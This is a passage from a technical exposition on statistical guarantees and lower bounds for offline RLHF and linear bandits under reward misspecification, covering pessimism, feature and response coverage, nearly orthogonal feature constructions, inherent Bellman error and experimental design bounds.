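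Jin and colleagues' guarantee for pessimism requires a penalty that, with high probability, is at least as large as the estimation error at every state and action. They call such a penalty an uncertainty quantifier and prove that the regret is then at most twice the average penalty along the optimal policy. With unlimited data, the error is the residual, so a valid penalty on length 6 relative to length 2 would have to be at least 6. At n = 10,000, the linear penalty is about 200 times too small. Jin and colleagues call their theorem for linear problems "assumption-free" because it assumes nothing about coverage, but it does assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

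The response coverage of a policy π, measured by C(π), limits only that policy's average residual. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this residual is at most √C(π) times the root-mean-square residual under the data policy. The factor √C(π) is √3 for the comparator in the example and infinite for the policy that answers with length 6. Because an infinite factor gives no control over the residual, some repairs penalize poor response coverage directly.

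Adding a KL penalty to the objective doesn't change either error term, because the true and estimated objectives contain the same penalty for any given policy and it cancels. The penalty remains only in the optimization error. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) analyze this regularized objective in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They conclude that standard RLHF, which has no pessimism, converges to the optimal policy only if the comparisons cover the entire space of prompts and responses. Their pessimistic method needs less coverage, but its analysis assumes a linear reward.

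Safety constraints have the same weakness. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) maximize one group's reward while guaranteeing a minimum average reward to a protected group, assuming that both rewards are linear. To certify that a policy meets the minimum, they subtract a feature-coverage penalty from its estimated reward for the protected group. The certificate holds even for policies chosen using the same data, because a single confidence statement about the weights covers all policies at once. They note that fitting a linear head to a frozen neural network does not establish realizability, and that under misspecification the error bounds must include approximation error, which "need not vanish with more preference data".

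The length example shows how such a certificate can fail. Suppose the protected group's reward is x − x²/4 and the required minimum is 1. With 10,000 comparisons and the same confidence constant, length 6 has an estimated reward of 3 and a penalty of 0.04, so it passes with a margin of 1.96 even though its true reward is −3.

Steier lists offline reinforcement learning under misspecification as an open problem, but slightly overstates the case by saying that existing guarantees assume exact realizability. Amortila and colleagues have an offline guarantee that allows a uniform error if response coverage is good.

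### Two rewards that produce the same data

A better algorithm cannot solve the problem from the comparisons alone. Keep the comparisons between lengths 0, 1 and 2, and consider two possible true rewards:

r₁(x) = x − x²/4 and r₂(x) = x − x²/4 + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/15.

The extra term in r₂ is zero at lengths 0, 1 and 2, and it is 8 at length 6. Length 6 is therefore better than length 2 by 4 under r₂, although it is worse by 4 under r₁. Every comparison in the data has the same win probabilities under both rewards, so the data have the same distribution, and any learner answers with length 6 with the same probability q. Its expected regret is at least 4q under r₁ and at least 4(1 − q) under r₂. These bounds add up to 4, so the expected regret is at least 2 under at least one of the rewards.

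More generally, two rewards can agree on every compared response but differ by D on one other response, which is D/2 better than the best compared response under one reward and D/2 worse under the other. A learner that always chooses the same response loses at least D/2 under one of the two rewards. Randomizing, or letting noise in the data decide, can reduce the worst-case loss to D/4 but no further. The bound doesn't depend on n, and it applies to any method that uses the same comparisons, including pessimistic methods and neural networks.

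A learner could give only responses that annotators have compared. In the length example, it could then have no regret under r₁, but its regret under r₂ would be at least 4. It could have no regret under either reward if it were measured only against policies that also stick to compared responses. The lower bound therefore doesn't rule out guarantees that are relative only to policies with response coverage.

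When the data cover the features, two exactly linear rewards that agree on every compared pair also agree on any new pair. This is because the new pair's feature difference w is a weighted sum of the compared ones, w = c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ, so the compared reward differences determine the new one. In the length example, two linear rewards that agree on 1 against 0 have the same slope, so they agree on 6 against 2. If w is not such a sum, feature coverage is infinite and linear rewards can also disagree on the new pair. Noise in a finite number of comparisons also lets two linear rewards differ by an amount of order ‖w‖/√n, but this difference shrinks as data accumulate.

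The argument weakens gradually if each reward is only within ε of the span. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of linear rewards that come this close to the two rewards. A residual is then at most ε at each response, so the two rewards' residual differences on a pair can disagree by up to 4ε. Since the rewards agree on the compared pairs, (θ₁ − θ₂) · uᵢ can be as large as 4ε instead of zero. Adding up these errors along w, and the residuals of the new pair itself, gives

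|difference between the two rewards on the new pair| ≤ 4ε · (1 + |c₁| + … + |cₙ|).

In the length example, the combination with the smallest coefficients for comparing lengths 6 and 2 is twice the difference between lengths 2 and 0, so the bound is 12ε. With d features the coefficients can be larger, and the factor multiplying ε can grow like √d even for well-chosen comparisons.

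## Lower bounds: accurate features can leave the best response hidden

Even if some weighted sum of the features gives every response nearly the right reward, finding the best response can take about as many trials as it would without features. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) proved this for decisions over several steps. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) adapted the argument to a bandit, where it applies directly to choosing a response to a prompt.

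### Searching for one good response among k

Suppose a prompt has k possible responses. One has a true reward of 1 and the others have a true reward of 0. The learner picks a response, observes its exact reward and uses the result to decide what to try next. It stops when it can name the good response with certainty.

This setting is easier than offline RLHF, where the learner can't choose the comparisons and each one gives one noisy bit. Two reward queries can simulate one comparison, so a search that needs N queries needs at least N/2 comparisons.

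Without features, the learner can only try responses one by one. To prove it, let the good response be equally likely to be any of the k, and take a learner that doesn't randomize. Every reward it sees before finding the good response is 0, so it tries the responses in an order that doesn't depend on which one is good. The good response is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, and the average number of queries is (1 + 2 + … + k)/k = (k + 1)/2. A learner that randomizes is a random choice among such orders, so it can't have a lower average, and for at least one position of the good response it needs at least the average. (Lattimore and colleagues give (k + 1)/2 as the exact answer. A learner that has seen k − 1 zeros can infer the last reward without a query, so the exact answer is smaller by 1/k.)

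With a million responses, the search takes about 500,000 queries on average.

### Features that fit every possible reward

Now give each response a feature vector of length 1, such that the inner product of any two vectors is between −ε and ε. Vectors like these are nearly orthogonal. A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly orthogonal vectors, but it has room for k nearly orthogonal ones whenever

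d ≥ 8 · log(k)/ε²,

with the natural logarithm. So the number of vectors can grow exponentially with d.

Du and colleagues prove this by drawing the k vectors at random from the unit sphere. By symmetry, the inner product of two random vectors has the same distribution as the first coordinate of one of them. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so each has mean 1/d. By a standard tail bound, the square of the first coordinate exceeds b/d with probability at most exp(−b/4), for any b of at least 6. Setting b = 8 · log(k) makes this probability at most 1/k², and the condition on d makes b/d at most ε². A given pair therefore has an inner product outside the allowed range with probability at most 1/k². There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any of them fails is below one half, and suitable vectors must exist.

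Whichever response is the good one, these features approximate the reward with uniform error at most ε. If g is the good response, the weights θ = φ(g) give it a score of φ(g) · φ(g) = 1, which is exactly its reward. Any other response y scores φ(g) · φ(y), which is within ε of its reward of 0.

But the same feature map, built without using g, works for all k possible positions of g, so knowing the features gives the learner no information about which response is good. Accurate weights exist, but the learner would have to know g to write them down. The search still takes (k + 1)/2 queries on average, up to the correction of 1/k.

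For a million responses and ε = 0.1, the condition requires d = 11,053, which is less than the 12,288 features of GPT-3. (The tail bound is loose, and about half as many features would be enough.) The search then takes about 45 times the 11,053 queries that would suffice if the reward were exactly linear.

### The same problem with a fixed dataset

A dataset of 10,000 comparisons contains at most 20,000 different responses. If they were chosen without knowing which response is good, the chance that the dataset includes the good one is at most 2%. Otherwise the learner has to guess among at least 980,000 others and is almost never right, whereas a random guess is right half the time when only two rewards fit the data. Averaged over the possible positions of the good response, the regret is at least 0.98 for any algorithm.

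Feature coverage does not show whether the data include the good response. Suppose annotators have compared half a million responses, not including the good one, in random pairs, many times each. Each response wins half its comparisons, so maximum likelihood sets all the weights to zero and fits the data perfectly. The features are spread evenly over all directions, so the coverage norm of the difference between two responses is about √d, or 105, whether or not annotators have seen either of them. A pessimistic learner therefore gives the good response the same estimated reward and nearly the same penalty as all the others.

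The problem doesn't show up in the average error either. If the data policy samples all million responses equally often, setting every weight to zero already brings ε_avg down to 1/√k = 0.001 or less. Lattimore and colleagues point out that supervised learning, where only this average error matters, has no comparable lower bound. Its mean squared error is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d multiplying ε².

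Policies with good response coverage can only rarely give the good response. If C(π) is at most 100 here, the policy gives it with probability at most √(100/1,000,000), or 1%. A learner that never finds the good response loses at most 0.01 against such a policy.

KL regularization can have a similar effect. Let the reference policy be uniform over the million responses. With β = 0.1, the optimal regularized policy gives the good response about 22,000 times as much probability as any other, but that is only 2% of the total. A learner that keeps the reference policy loses 0.002 on the regularized objective. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy almost always chooses the good response, and keeping the reference policy loses 0.31. The hidden response therefore matters mainly when regularization is weak, with β below about 0.07 in this example.

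### How the cost depends on the accuracy required

Lattimore and colleagues also bound the cost of finding a response within δ of the best. They give the good response a reward of δ instead of 1 and use the weights δ · φ(g). The inner products now only have to be within ε/δ of zero, so the same number of dimensions has room for a different number of responses. For any δ above ε, there are features and a set of responses for which the learner needs at least

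½ · exp((d − 1)(ε/δ)²/8)

queries on average.

With d = 10,001 features and a permitted loss of δ = 10ε, the exponent is 12.5 and the bound is about 134,000 queries. Halving the permitted loss to 5ε raises the exponent to 50 and the bound to about 2.6 × 10²¹ queries, which makes the search impossible in practice. At δ = 20ε, the bound is only 11 queries, far fewer than the number of features. Lattimore and colleagues prove that a loss of order ε√d is always achievable with little more than d well-chosen queries.

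The bound for δ = 5ε needs about 5 × 10²¹ different responses. That is a small number for text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives more five-token sequences than that. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but at ordinary response lengths there are more than enough sensible ones.

*On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) shows that the gap between the best response and the next best also matters. If ε is larger than about this gap divided by √d, there are problems where a learner loses the full gap on every round until it has had time to try nearly every response. After that, an ordinary bandit algorithm that ignores the features does as well as one that uses them.

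Assuming that only a few features matter weakens the lower bound, but the bound is still exponential. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) applies the same search problem to weights with only s nonzero entries. The number of possible locations for the good response is then exponential in s instead of d.

A learner that relies too much on linearity can also fail when the reward of a single response isn't linear. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) considers any algorithm with the best possible regret rate on exactly linear problems, which is d√T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Such an algorithm rarely tries responses that the linear fit ranks low. If the reward of one of those responses is raised until it is the best, almost nothing the algorithm observes changes, so its regret grows in proportion to T. The error here is large but affects only one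 response, whereas in the construction of Du and colleagues it is small everywhere.

### Are such features realistic?

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, replied that the features in this construction are uninformative. Anyone can generate them without knowing anything about the reward. They rewrite the condition on the dimension as

ε√d ≥ √(8 · log(k)),

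which gives an error level that useless features can reach if there are enough of them. For a million responses, this level is 0.38 with 768 features, 0.16 with 4,096 and 0.09 with 12,288. An error of 0.16 with 4,096 features may look small next to a best reward of 1, but random features do just as well when the reward is a single good response.

Van Roy and Dong also prove that learning is efficient when ε√d is small enough. Their learner keeps all the weight vectors that are consistent with the observed rewards up to an error of ε, and it next tries the response on which these vectors disagree most. If ε√d is at most 1/100, it finds a response within 1/4 of the best after about 28 trials per feature. For 4,096 features this is about 113,000 trials, however many responses there are. To get such a small error, features must contain information about the reward. (They state the lower bound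 as 2^d trials, but their lemma only supports exp(dε²/8).)

The two results leave a wide gap. With 4,096 features and a million responses, the hard construction works only when ε is at least 0.16, and the guarantee holds only when ε is at most 0.00016. Van Roy and Dong say they chose the 1/100 for simplicity and that their theorem covers part of the gap. Their learner also has to know ε. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) argues that knowing a problem is misspecified, without knowing any bound on the error, is effectively the same as knowing nothing about its structure. Once the permitted error exceeds a constant no larger than the range of the rewards, the paper's lower bound for the linear problem equals the one for a problem without features.

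Du and colleagues are more pessimistic and write that "almost all feature extractors" induce a hard instance. They mean that features drawn at random from the unit sphere are nearly orthogonal with high probability, so a reward with one hidden good response exists for almost any such draw. At the smallest permitted d, their proof gives a probability of only one half, but doubling d raises it to 1 − 1/(2k²). The result concerns random features and a reward chosen to be hard for them, so it doesn't imply that a trained language model's features are hard for actual human preferences.

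Unlike random features, trained features are usually similar for similar responses. With a limit on the length of the weights, a linear reward then can't be high for one response and low for its near-copies. But the lower-bound argument works just as well with a million groups of similar responses, one of which is good.

Features can also be informative about most of the reward and still miss something valuable. Suppose the true reward is a linear function of some good features, plus a bonus of 1 for one of a million responses that the linear part scores equally. Adding 11,053 nearly orthogonal features to the good ones again makes the uniform error at most 0.1. The learner can easily learn the linear part, but finding the bonus still takes about 500,000 queries.

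Special structure in the features can make errors much less harmful. Maran and Szepesvári (2026) prove this for some smooth, wave-like features in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*. Nobody has shown that a language model's features have this structure.

### Several steps with approximate values

In a multi-turn task, such as a long conversation or a job that requires calling tools, each decision affects the next. Theorists model such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each of H steps, the learner sees a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it and then following a given policy. Linear theories usually assume that Q-values are weighted sums of known features.

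Du and colleagues' original example is a binary tree with H levels of states and two actions in each state. One of the 2^(H−1) states at the last level has a reward of 1, and the learner knows everything about the tree except which state that is. The state-action pairs have nearly orthogonal features, so linear functions approximate the Q-values of every policy with an error of at most ε. If ε is at least of order √(H/d), where d is the number of features, finding a nearly optimal policy takes a number of episodes exponential in H. With H = 20 and ε = 0.1, 22,182 features are enough to build the example, and a learner that succeeds with probability 0.9 needs about 472,000 episodes in the worst case.

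This is the bandit bound applied to the tree's k = 2^(H−1) end states. Since log(k) grows linearly with H, the error level √(8 · log(k)/d) is of order √(H/d).

The tree bound also applies to a single response, because a language model writes it one token at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the learner knows exactly what state each action leads to. A complete response is a path through the tree. The tree version adds to the bandit version by showing that features still don't help the learner find the best response even if they also predict the value of every unfinished response to within ε.

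### Several steps with exactly linear values

In a one-step problem with an exactly linear reward and data that cover the features well, ordinary least squares finds the weights. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that similar conditions are not enough over several steps. Even when the Q-values of every policy are exactly linear and the data have the best possible feature coverage, any offline learner needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the value of a policy to within a constant, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. For d = 100 and H = 5, that is about 300 million samples.

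This happens because small errors grow at every step. Let m = d/2, and suppose the data cover m states whose features are orthogonal unit vectors and whose values all equal v. Another state, absent from the data, has a feature vector equal to the sum of those vectors divided by √m. This vector also has length 1, but linearity makes the state's value √m · v. If the covered states at each step lead to the uncovered state of the next step, values grow by a factor of √m with each step back from the end. A final reward of m^(−H/2) then becomes a value of about 1 at the start. The learner needs about m^H samples to distinguish this reward from zero in noisy data.

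Wang and colleagues extend the bound from estimating values to choosing a policy. They add an initial choice between a fixed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem, so a learner can choose well only if it can estimate the hard problem's value.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that an offline learner can need about (1/(1 − γ))^d data points even when someone who knows the class of problems picks the best possible data distribution and the learner sees the exact reward and transition probabilities at every point. This result is for tasks without a fixed end, where a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t. Each observation relates the value of a state to the value of the next state, so it only constrains the weights along φ − γφ′, where φ and φ′ are the feature vectors of the two states. If φ′ = φ/γ, this difference is zero and the observation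 gives no information about the weights. Some of these problems are easy for a learner that can choose each query after seeing earlier answers.

The data in these examples don't have good response coverage. Adding it would be enough in one-step RLHF, as Zhan and colleagues' bound showed for any class that contains the true reward. But Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it isn't enough over several steps. In their construction, no policy reaches any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as the data do, and the class contains only two functions but includes the exact Q-values of every policy. Any learner still needs at least a constant times S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states. In a conversation the state is everything said so far, so S is enormous.

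Foster and colleagues' data include states that no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations, and the learner can't work out where its actions lead. When the data come only from running policies, the lower bound is somewhat weaker, but it is still polynomial in the number of states or exponential in the coverage ratio or the effective length of the task. The main result also holds for tasks with only three steps.

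None of these bounds for exactly linear or exactly realizable values applies to one-step RLHF. They rely on problems where the learner must infer how a decision affects what happens later, such as how a user will reply, from data that don't show it clearly. A single response also involves many token choices, but the learner knows what text each choice produces and can treat the whole response as one action.

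### Inherent Bellman error

Offline learning over several steps becomes feasible under a stronger assumption about the features. The Bellman backup of a linear value function for step h + 1 gives, for each state and action at step h, the immediate reward plus the expected value of the best action at the next step. The inherent Bellman error ε_BE is the largest distance between any such backup and the linear function nearest to it. In a one-step task, the backup is just the reward, so ε_BE is the uniform error ε.

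Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an efficient algorithm whose regret against any comparator is at most

(feature coverage of the comparator) × (a polynomial in d and H) × (√ε_BE + 1/√n).

The data needs to cover only the comparator well, as with pessimism in one-step RLHF. Wang and colleagues' hard examples don't contradict this guarantee, because their inherent Bellman error is at least a constant.

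The square root magnifies small errors, so an error of 0.0001 contributes 0.01 before multiplication by the other factors. Golowich and Moitra prove that no offline algorithm can avoid the square root, even with two features, two steps and four actions. In the one-step case, a learner that knows ε can widen its confidence set to account for the error and keep the loss proportional to ε.

A simplified version of their example has two possible states at the second step. In one, the actions have features (1, 1 − e) and (−1, 1 + e), and in the other, (1, 1 + e) and (−1, 1 − e), where e = ε_BE/2. The learner can tell from the data that the second weight is 1, but not whether the first weight is 1 or −1, or which state it will reach. A comparator that takes each action half the time has average features (0, 1) and a value of 1 in every case. A learner that maximizes the part of the reward it knows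 picks the action whose second feature is 1 + e rather than 1 − e. If the first weight has the wrong sign, this small difference in features leads the learner to a value of only e, compared with the comparator's 1.

Here the learner could also take each action half the time. Golowich and Moitra therefore add states where the difference between the actions grows to about √ε_BE. A learner that randomizes between the actions can then lose about that much, so limiting the loss in one case means losing on the order of √ε_BE in another. The comparator in their proof isn't the optimal policy, and they leave open whether the square root is necessary when the comparator is optimal.

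Learners that collect their own data can do better. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves a regret bound over K episodes whose misspecification term is proportional to K · ε_BE, so the loss per episode from misspecification is linear in ε_BE. Online learners still face the original search problem. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) places a copy of that problem at each of H steps, with rewards scaled down to about 1/H.

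RLHF usually adds a KL penalty, which changes the backup. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) defines the error for this case by requiring the class at each step to contain a function within a fixed distance of the regularized backup. This requirement covers only the backups the algorithm computes, so it is weaker than a requirement on every possible value function. The paper analyzes online learning, so it doesn't settle whether KL regularization removes the square root from the offline bound.

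## How much the approximation error is multiplied, for chosen and for logged data

For any feature map, a learner can avoid the exponential search if it accepts a loss of order ε√d. All but the last step of the proof by Lattimore and colleagues also applies to data the learner didn't choose, as in offline RLHF.

### Choosing which responses to score

Take a single prompt with k responses, and suppose the learner can look up the true reward of any response it picks. A design assigns each response y a weight p(y), and the weights add up to 1. Define

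G = Σ p(y) φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ and ‖v‖ = √(vᵀG⁻¹v).

This is the feature-coverage norm with single responses instead of compared pairs. A good design keeps the norm small for every response, including those it never queries.

Under any design, the weighted average of ‖φ(y)‖² is exactly d, so the largest value is at least d. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem (1960), some design attains this bound, so every response has a squared norm of at most d. The same design maximizes the determinant of G. The responses it uses have feature vectors on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid centred at zero that contains all the feature vectors.

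The theorem allows this design to use up to d(d + 1)/2 responses, or about 8.4 million for d = 4,096. If the squared norms may go up to 2d, there is a design with at most 4d · log(log d) + 16 responses, or about 34,700. That number doesn't depend on k, but computing the design takes on the order of kd² steps and requires going through the features of every response. A computer can do this for a million candidate responses, but not for all possible texts.

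### The proof of the √d bound

The learner looks up the rewards of the responses in the design and fits a linear reward by least squares, weighting each response by p(y). Let θ be weights whose residuals Δ(y) are at most ε everywhere. The fitted weights are

θ̂ = G⁻¹ Σ p(y) r*(y) φ(y) = θ + G⁻¹ Σ p(y) Δ(y) φ(y).

For any response z, looked up or not, this gives

|φ(z) · (θ̂ − θ)| ≤ ε Σ p(y) |φ(z)ᵀG⁻¹φ(y)| ≤ ε √(Σ p(y) (φ(z)ᵀG⁻¹φ(y))²) = ε‖φ(z)‖ ≤ ε√(2d).

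The first inequality holds because no residual exceeds ε, and the next because an average of absolute values is never more than the root mean square. The final one is the property of the design. Adding the residual of z itself, the fitted score of every response is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of its true reward. A learner that picks the highest score may overrate its choice by that much and underrate the best response by that much, so its regret is at most

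2ε(1 + √(2d)).

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1.83. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no choice can lose more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. It is informative only when ε is below about 0.0055, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires ε of about 0.00055. If the looked-up rewards are wrong by up to β, the bound on the score error grows by β√(2d).

### Why the maximum creates the factor

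The average prediction error in supervised learning has no such factor, even though the fit is the same. Least squares projects the residuals onto the span of the features, which can't make them larger on average, so the scores under θ̂ and θ differ by at most ε in root mean square over the design's own responses. For the score of one response z to shift by as much as ε‖φ(z)‖, the residuals must all push that score in the same direction. Any particular set of residuals can do this to only a few responses, but a learner that picks the highest-scoring response can go wrong if even one is badly overrated.

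This happens in a constructed example where 4,096 responses each have a different single feature, equal to 1, and two more responses, P and Q, have a little of every feature. All the feature vectors have length 1, and looking up the 4,096 single-feature responses with equal weight is an optimal design.

| Response | True reward | Score with every weight −0.0049 | Fitted score, every weight 0.0001 |
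|---|---|---|---|
| Each single-feature response | 0.0001 | −0.0049 | 0.0001 |
| P, every feature 1/64 | −0.3136 | −0.3136 | 0.0064 |
| Q, every feature −1/64 | 0.3136 | 0.3136 | −0.0064 |

The uniform error is at most 0.005 (third column). The fit is perfect on all the data, and its root-mean-square error over all 4,098 responses is only 0.007. But the 4,096 small residuals all have the same sign, and they add up in P and Q. The learner picks P, the worst response, with a regret of about 0.63. The bound for an optimal design, 2ε(1 + √d), is 0.65 here, so it is nearly tight for this method.

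The approximation error is multiplied by more when decisions span several steps. Lattimore and colleagues use the same kind of design to choose states and actions from which to run simulations, then use least squares to extend the estimated values to all other states. If a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, their error bound is of order ε√d/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, the extra factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. They believe this factor can't be improved.

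### When the data are already logged

Only the last inequality in the proof uses the design. For any other data, let p(y) be the share of response y in the log. With unlimited data, the score of a response z is then within

ε(1 + ‖φ(z)‖)

of its true reward. Comparisons give the same result with 2ε in place of ε, since the residuals of both responses matter. If w is the feature difference of a pair, least squares on reward differences has an error of at most 2ε(1 + ‖w‖) on that pair. In the length example, ε is 1 and the bound for length 6 against length 2 is 7.7, compared with an actual error of 6. For logistic regression on annotators' choices, the norm in this bound gets an extra factor of at most 1/(4γ), where γ is now the smallest slope of the logistic function. That factor is about 5.5 if reward differences can reach 3.

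With finite data, noise adds an error of order √(d/n) · ‖w‖, so poor feature coverage multiplies both the noise and the approximation error. Ignoring constants, noise is the larger part of the guarantee until n exceeds d/(4ε²), the point at which √(d/n) falls below 2ε. For d = 4,096, this takes about 10 million comparisons if ε = 0.01 and about 100,000 if ε = 0.1.

The norm depends on how often each response is in the log. Another measure depends only on which responses are there:

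λ = the largest value, over all weight vectors v, of (maximum of |v · φ(y)| over all responses) / (maximum of |v · φ(y)| over the logged responses).

If a linear function is small on every logged response, λ limits how large it can be on the others. Suppose the learner knows the logged rewards exactly and picks any weights that match them to within ε. The scores from these weights differ from those of θ by at most 2ε on each logged response, and so by at most 2λε on any response. Since θ is within ε of the true reward, every score the learner assigns is within ε(1 + 2λ) of the true reward.

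No method can guarantee an error below ε(1 + λ) when λ is above 1. Suppose v attains λ and is scaled so that its largest score on the log is ε. Its largest score over all responses is then λε, reached at some response outside the log. Let the true reward be zero on all logged responses, equal to v's score on the others, and larger in size by ε at that one response. This reward and its negative are both within ε of the span. Both produce a log of zeros, but they differ by 2ε(1 + λ) at that response, so any estimate there is wrong by at least ε(1 + λ) under one of them.

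Lattimore and colleagues state both bounds for the best possible choice of q responses to look up, but the same arguments work for logged data that nobody chose. Their paper has no matching lower bound for the easier task of finding a good response without estimating all the rewards.

Since λ is never more than the largest norm, a good design keeps it below √(2d). With a poor log, λ has no such limit, even with two features. Suppose the log contains responses with features (1, 0) and (1, h), but not a third response with features (0, 1). The third vector is 1/h times the difference of the other two, so λ = 2/h. For h = 0.01, λ is 200. If ε is also 0.01, the reward of the third response could be 2.01 or −2.01 when both logged rewards are 0. A learner that always gives the same response then has a regret of at least 2.01 in one of the two cases. If the log had contained (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead,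 λ would be 1.01 and every score would be within about 0.03 of the truth. The first log gives a large λ because its second feature hardly varies. This can't be seen from the number of feature vectors or from their lengths, which are all about 1.

### Regret over many rounds

A learner that collects its own data can apply the experimental design repeatedly. Lattimore and colleagues analyze an algorithm that works in phases. In each phase it computes a near-optimal design for the responses still under consideration, tries them in those proportions, fits their noisy rewards by least squares and drops the responses that score clearly below the best. The next phase uses about twice as many trials. Over n rounds, its expected total regret is at most a constant times

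√(dn · log(nk)) + εn√d · log(n).

As n grows, the average regret per round from the left term vanishes, but the right term still contributes about ε√d per round, up to the logarithm. The logarithm appears because each phase may drop the best remaining response and keep one that is up to order ε√d worse. A learner that knows ε can avoid this by widening the margin for dropping responses. The bound is tight up to logarithmic factors when the number of responses is comparable to the number of rounds.

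This algorithm needs the same set of responses in every round, whereas a chatbot gets a new prompt each time. The usual algorithm for changing prompts is LinUCB, which picks the response with the highest upper confidence bound. Lattimore and colleagues show that it can fail badly for arbitrarily small ε. In the first half of the rounds of their example, only one response is available at a time, and its features alternate between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The weights are (1/2, −1/2), but residuals of size ε reverse the sign of both rewards, so the fit converges to the opposite weights, (−1/2, 1/2). In the remaining rounds, the learner chooses between a response with features (2, 1) and reward 1/2, and one whose features and reward are all zero. The fitted reward for the better response is −1/2, and LinUCB never picks it.

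The total regret in this example is about n/4, not the n/2 given in the paper, because each wrong choice adds only 1/2. Making ε smaller only delays the failure, because the features seen in the early rounds shrink along with the residuals. In the terms used for logged data, λ is 3/ε, so ελ is 3 for every ε. A modified LinUCB with a larger confidence bonus brings the regret from misspecification back to about εn√(d · log n), but it requires ε as an input. According to *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Takemura and colleagues later obtained a similar bound without requiring ε, using an older algorithm, SupLinUCB.

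A single badly misfitted response can also make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, as *Misspecified Linear Bandits* shows with a counting argument. In a linear problem with about √T responses, an algorithm that keeps its regret near d√T can try inferior responses only about √T times in total. It therefore tries at least one of them only a handful of times, which is too few to notice reliably if that response is actually the best.

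Optimism can also fail with only two responses and one feature, as the paper shows for OFUL, a close relative of LinUCB. For example, if the features are 1 and 2 and the true rewards are −1 and −0.5, data on either response make the fitted weight negative. The response with the smaller feature then scores higher, so the learner settles on the response worth −1 and loses 0.5 in every round.

As a remedy, the paper proposes testing for linearity at the start. The algorithm samples d + 1 responses, checks whether a linear function fits their rewards and, if not, switches to a method that ignores the features. This works when the errors are spread over most responses, but it can't detect an error on a single response unless that response is sampled. With a million responses and d = 4,096, the chance of sampling it is 0.4%.

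### Large reward gaps and sparse weights

*On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* proves that if the best response beats every other by a clear margin (the gap) and ε is below about gap/√d, a learner can keep its total regret to about d²/gap, however many rounds it plays. When ε is above that threshold, the lower bound for hidden good responses applies.

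The algorithm gets this result by fitting only the rounds where the norm of the chosen response was above a threshold. There can be at most about d²/(gap)² of these. Approximation error widens a confidence interval by ε times the square root of the number of rounds in the fit, so using every round would eventually make the intervals useless. In the rounds left out, the estimate is already accurate to within the gap, so the chosen response is the best one.

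For d = 4,096 and a gap of 0.1, the threshold gap/√d is about 0.0016. The theorem's constants and logarithms lower the limit on ε to about 0.000002 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, features and weights have length at most 1, and the failure probability is 5%. The condition is even harder to meet for text, because the theorem uses the smallest nonzero gap, and slightly rewording an excellent answer may change its reward very little.

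Sparsity reduces the multiplication factor. If only s of the d weights are nonzero and the learner doesn't know which ones, the method in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* estimates every reward to within 3ε(1 + √(2s)) when rewards are noiseless. It fits a separate linear reward for each possible set of s features, using an experimental design for each. Whenever two fits disagree strongly about a response, the method looks up that response's reward and eliminates at least one of the fits.

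For s = 3 and ε = 0.01, the estimates are within about 0.10 of the truth, compared with 0.92 for the dense method at d = 4,096. But this method needs several queries for each of about 11 billion sets of three features, while the dense method needs about 34,700 queries in total. Another method in the paper reduces the error to 4ε, but it multiplies the number of sets by about (1/ε)^s.

The paper also has a less demanding method that compresses the features to fewer dimensions before fitting. Its error is of order (log k)^(1/4) · √ε, which doesn't depend on d. Without the unknown constant, this is 0.19 for a million responses and ε = 0.01, while ε√d is 0.64. If the candidates are all 200-token texts from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the error rises to 0.68, slightly more than ε√d.

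### Average error with general reward models

The bounds so far use the uniform error and mostly assume a linear class. Another line of work lets the learner fit any class of reward models and treats the fitting routine as a black box, called a regression oracle. The dimension d then drops out, and the number K of responses available for each prompt takes its place. Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, show that such a learner can keep the extra regret from misspecification to order

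√(KB) · T

over T rounds, where √B is a kind of average error. Earlier work had a bound of ε√K · T with the uniform error.

For each policy that the reward class can produce, the best-fitting model has some mean squared error on that policy's responses, and B is the largest of these errors. B therefore averages over prompts but takes the worst case over policies, and it differs from ε_avg. For a single prompt and a linear class, √B equals ε by the minimax theorem. In the example with paragraphs of explanation, √B is 1 although ε_avg is 0. Averaging over prompts helps when the errors are confined to a few of them. If the class has a residual of 1 on one prompt in 10,000 and fits all the others exactly, √B is at most 0.01.

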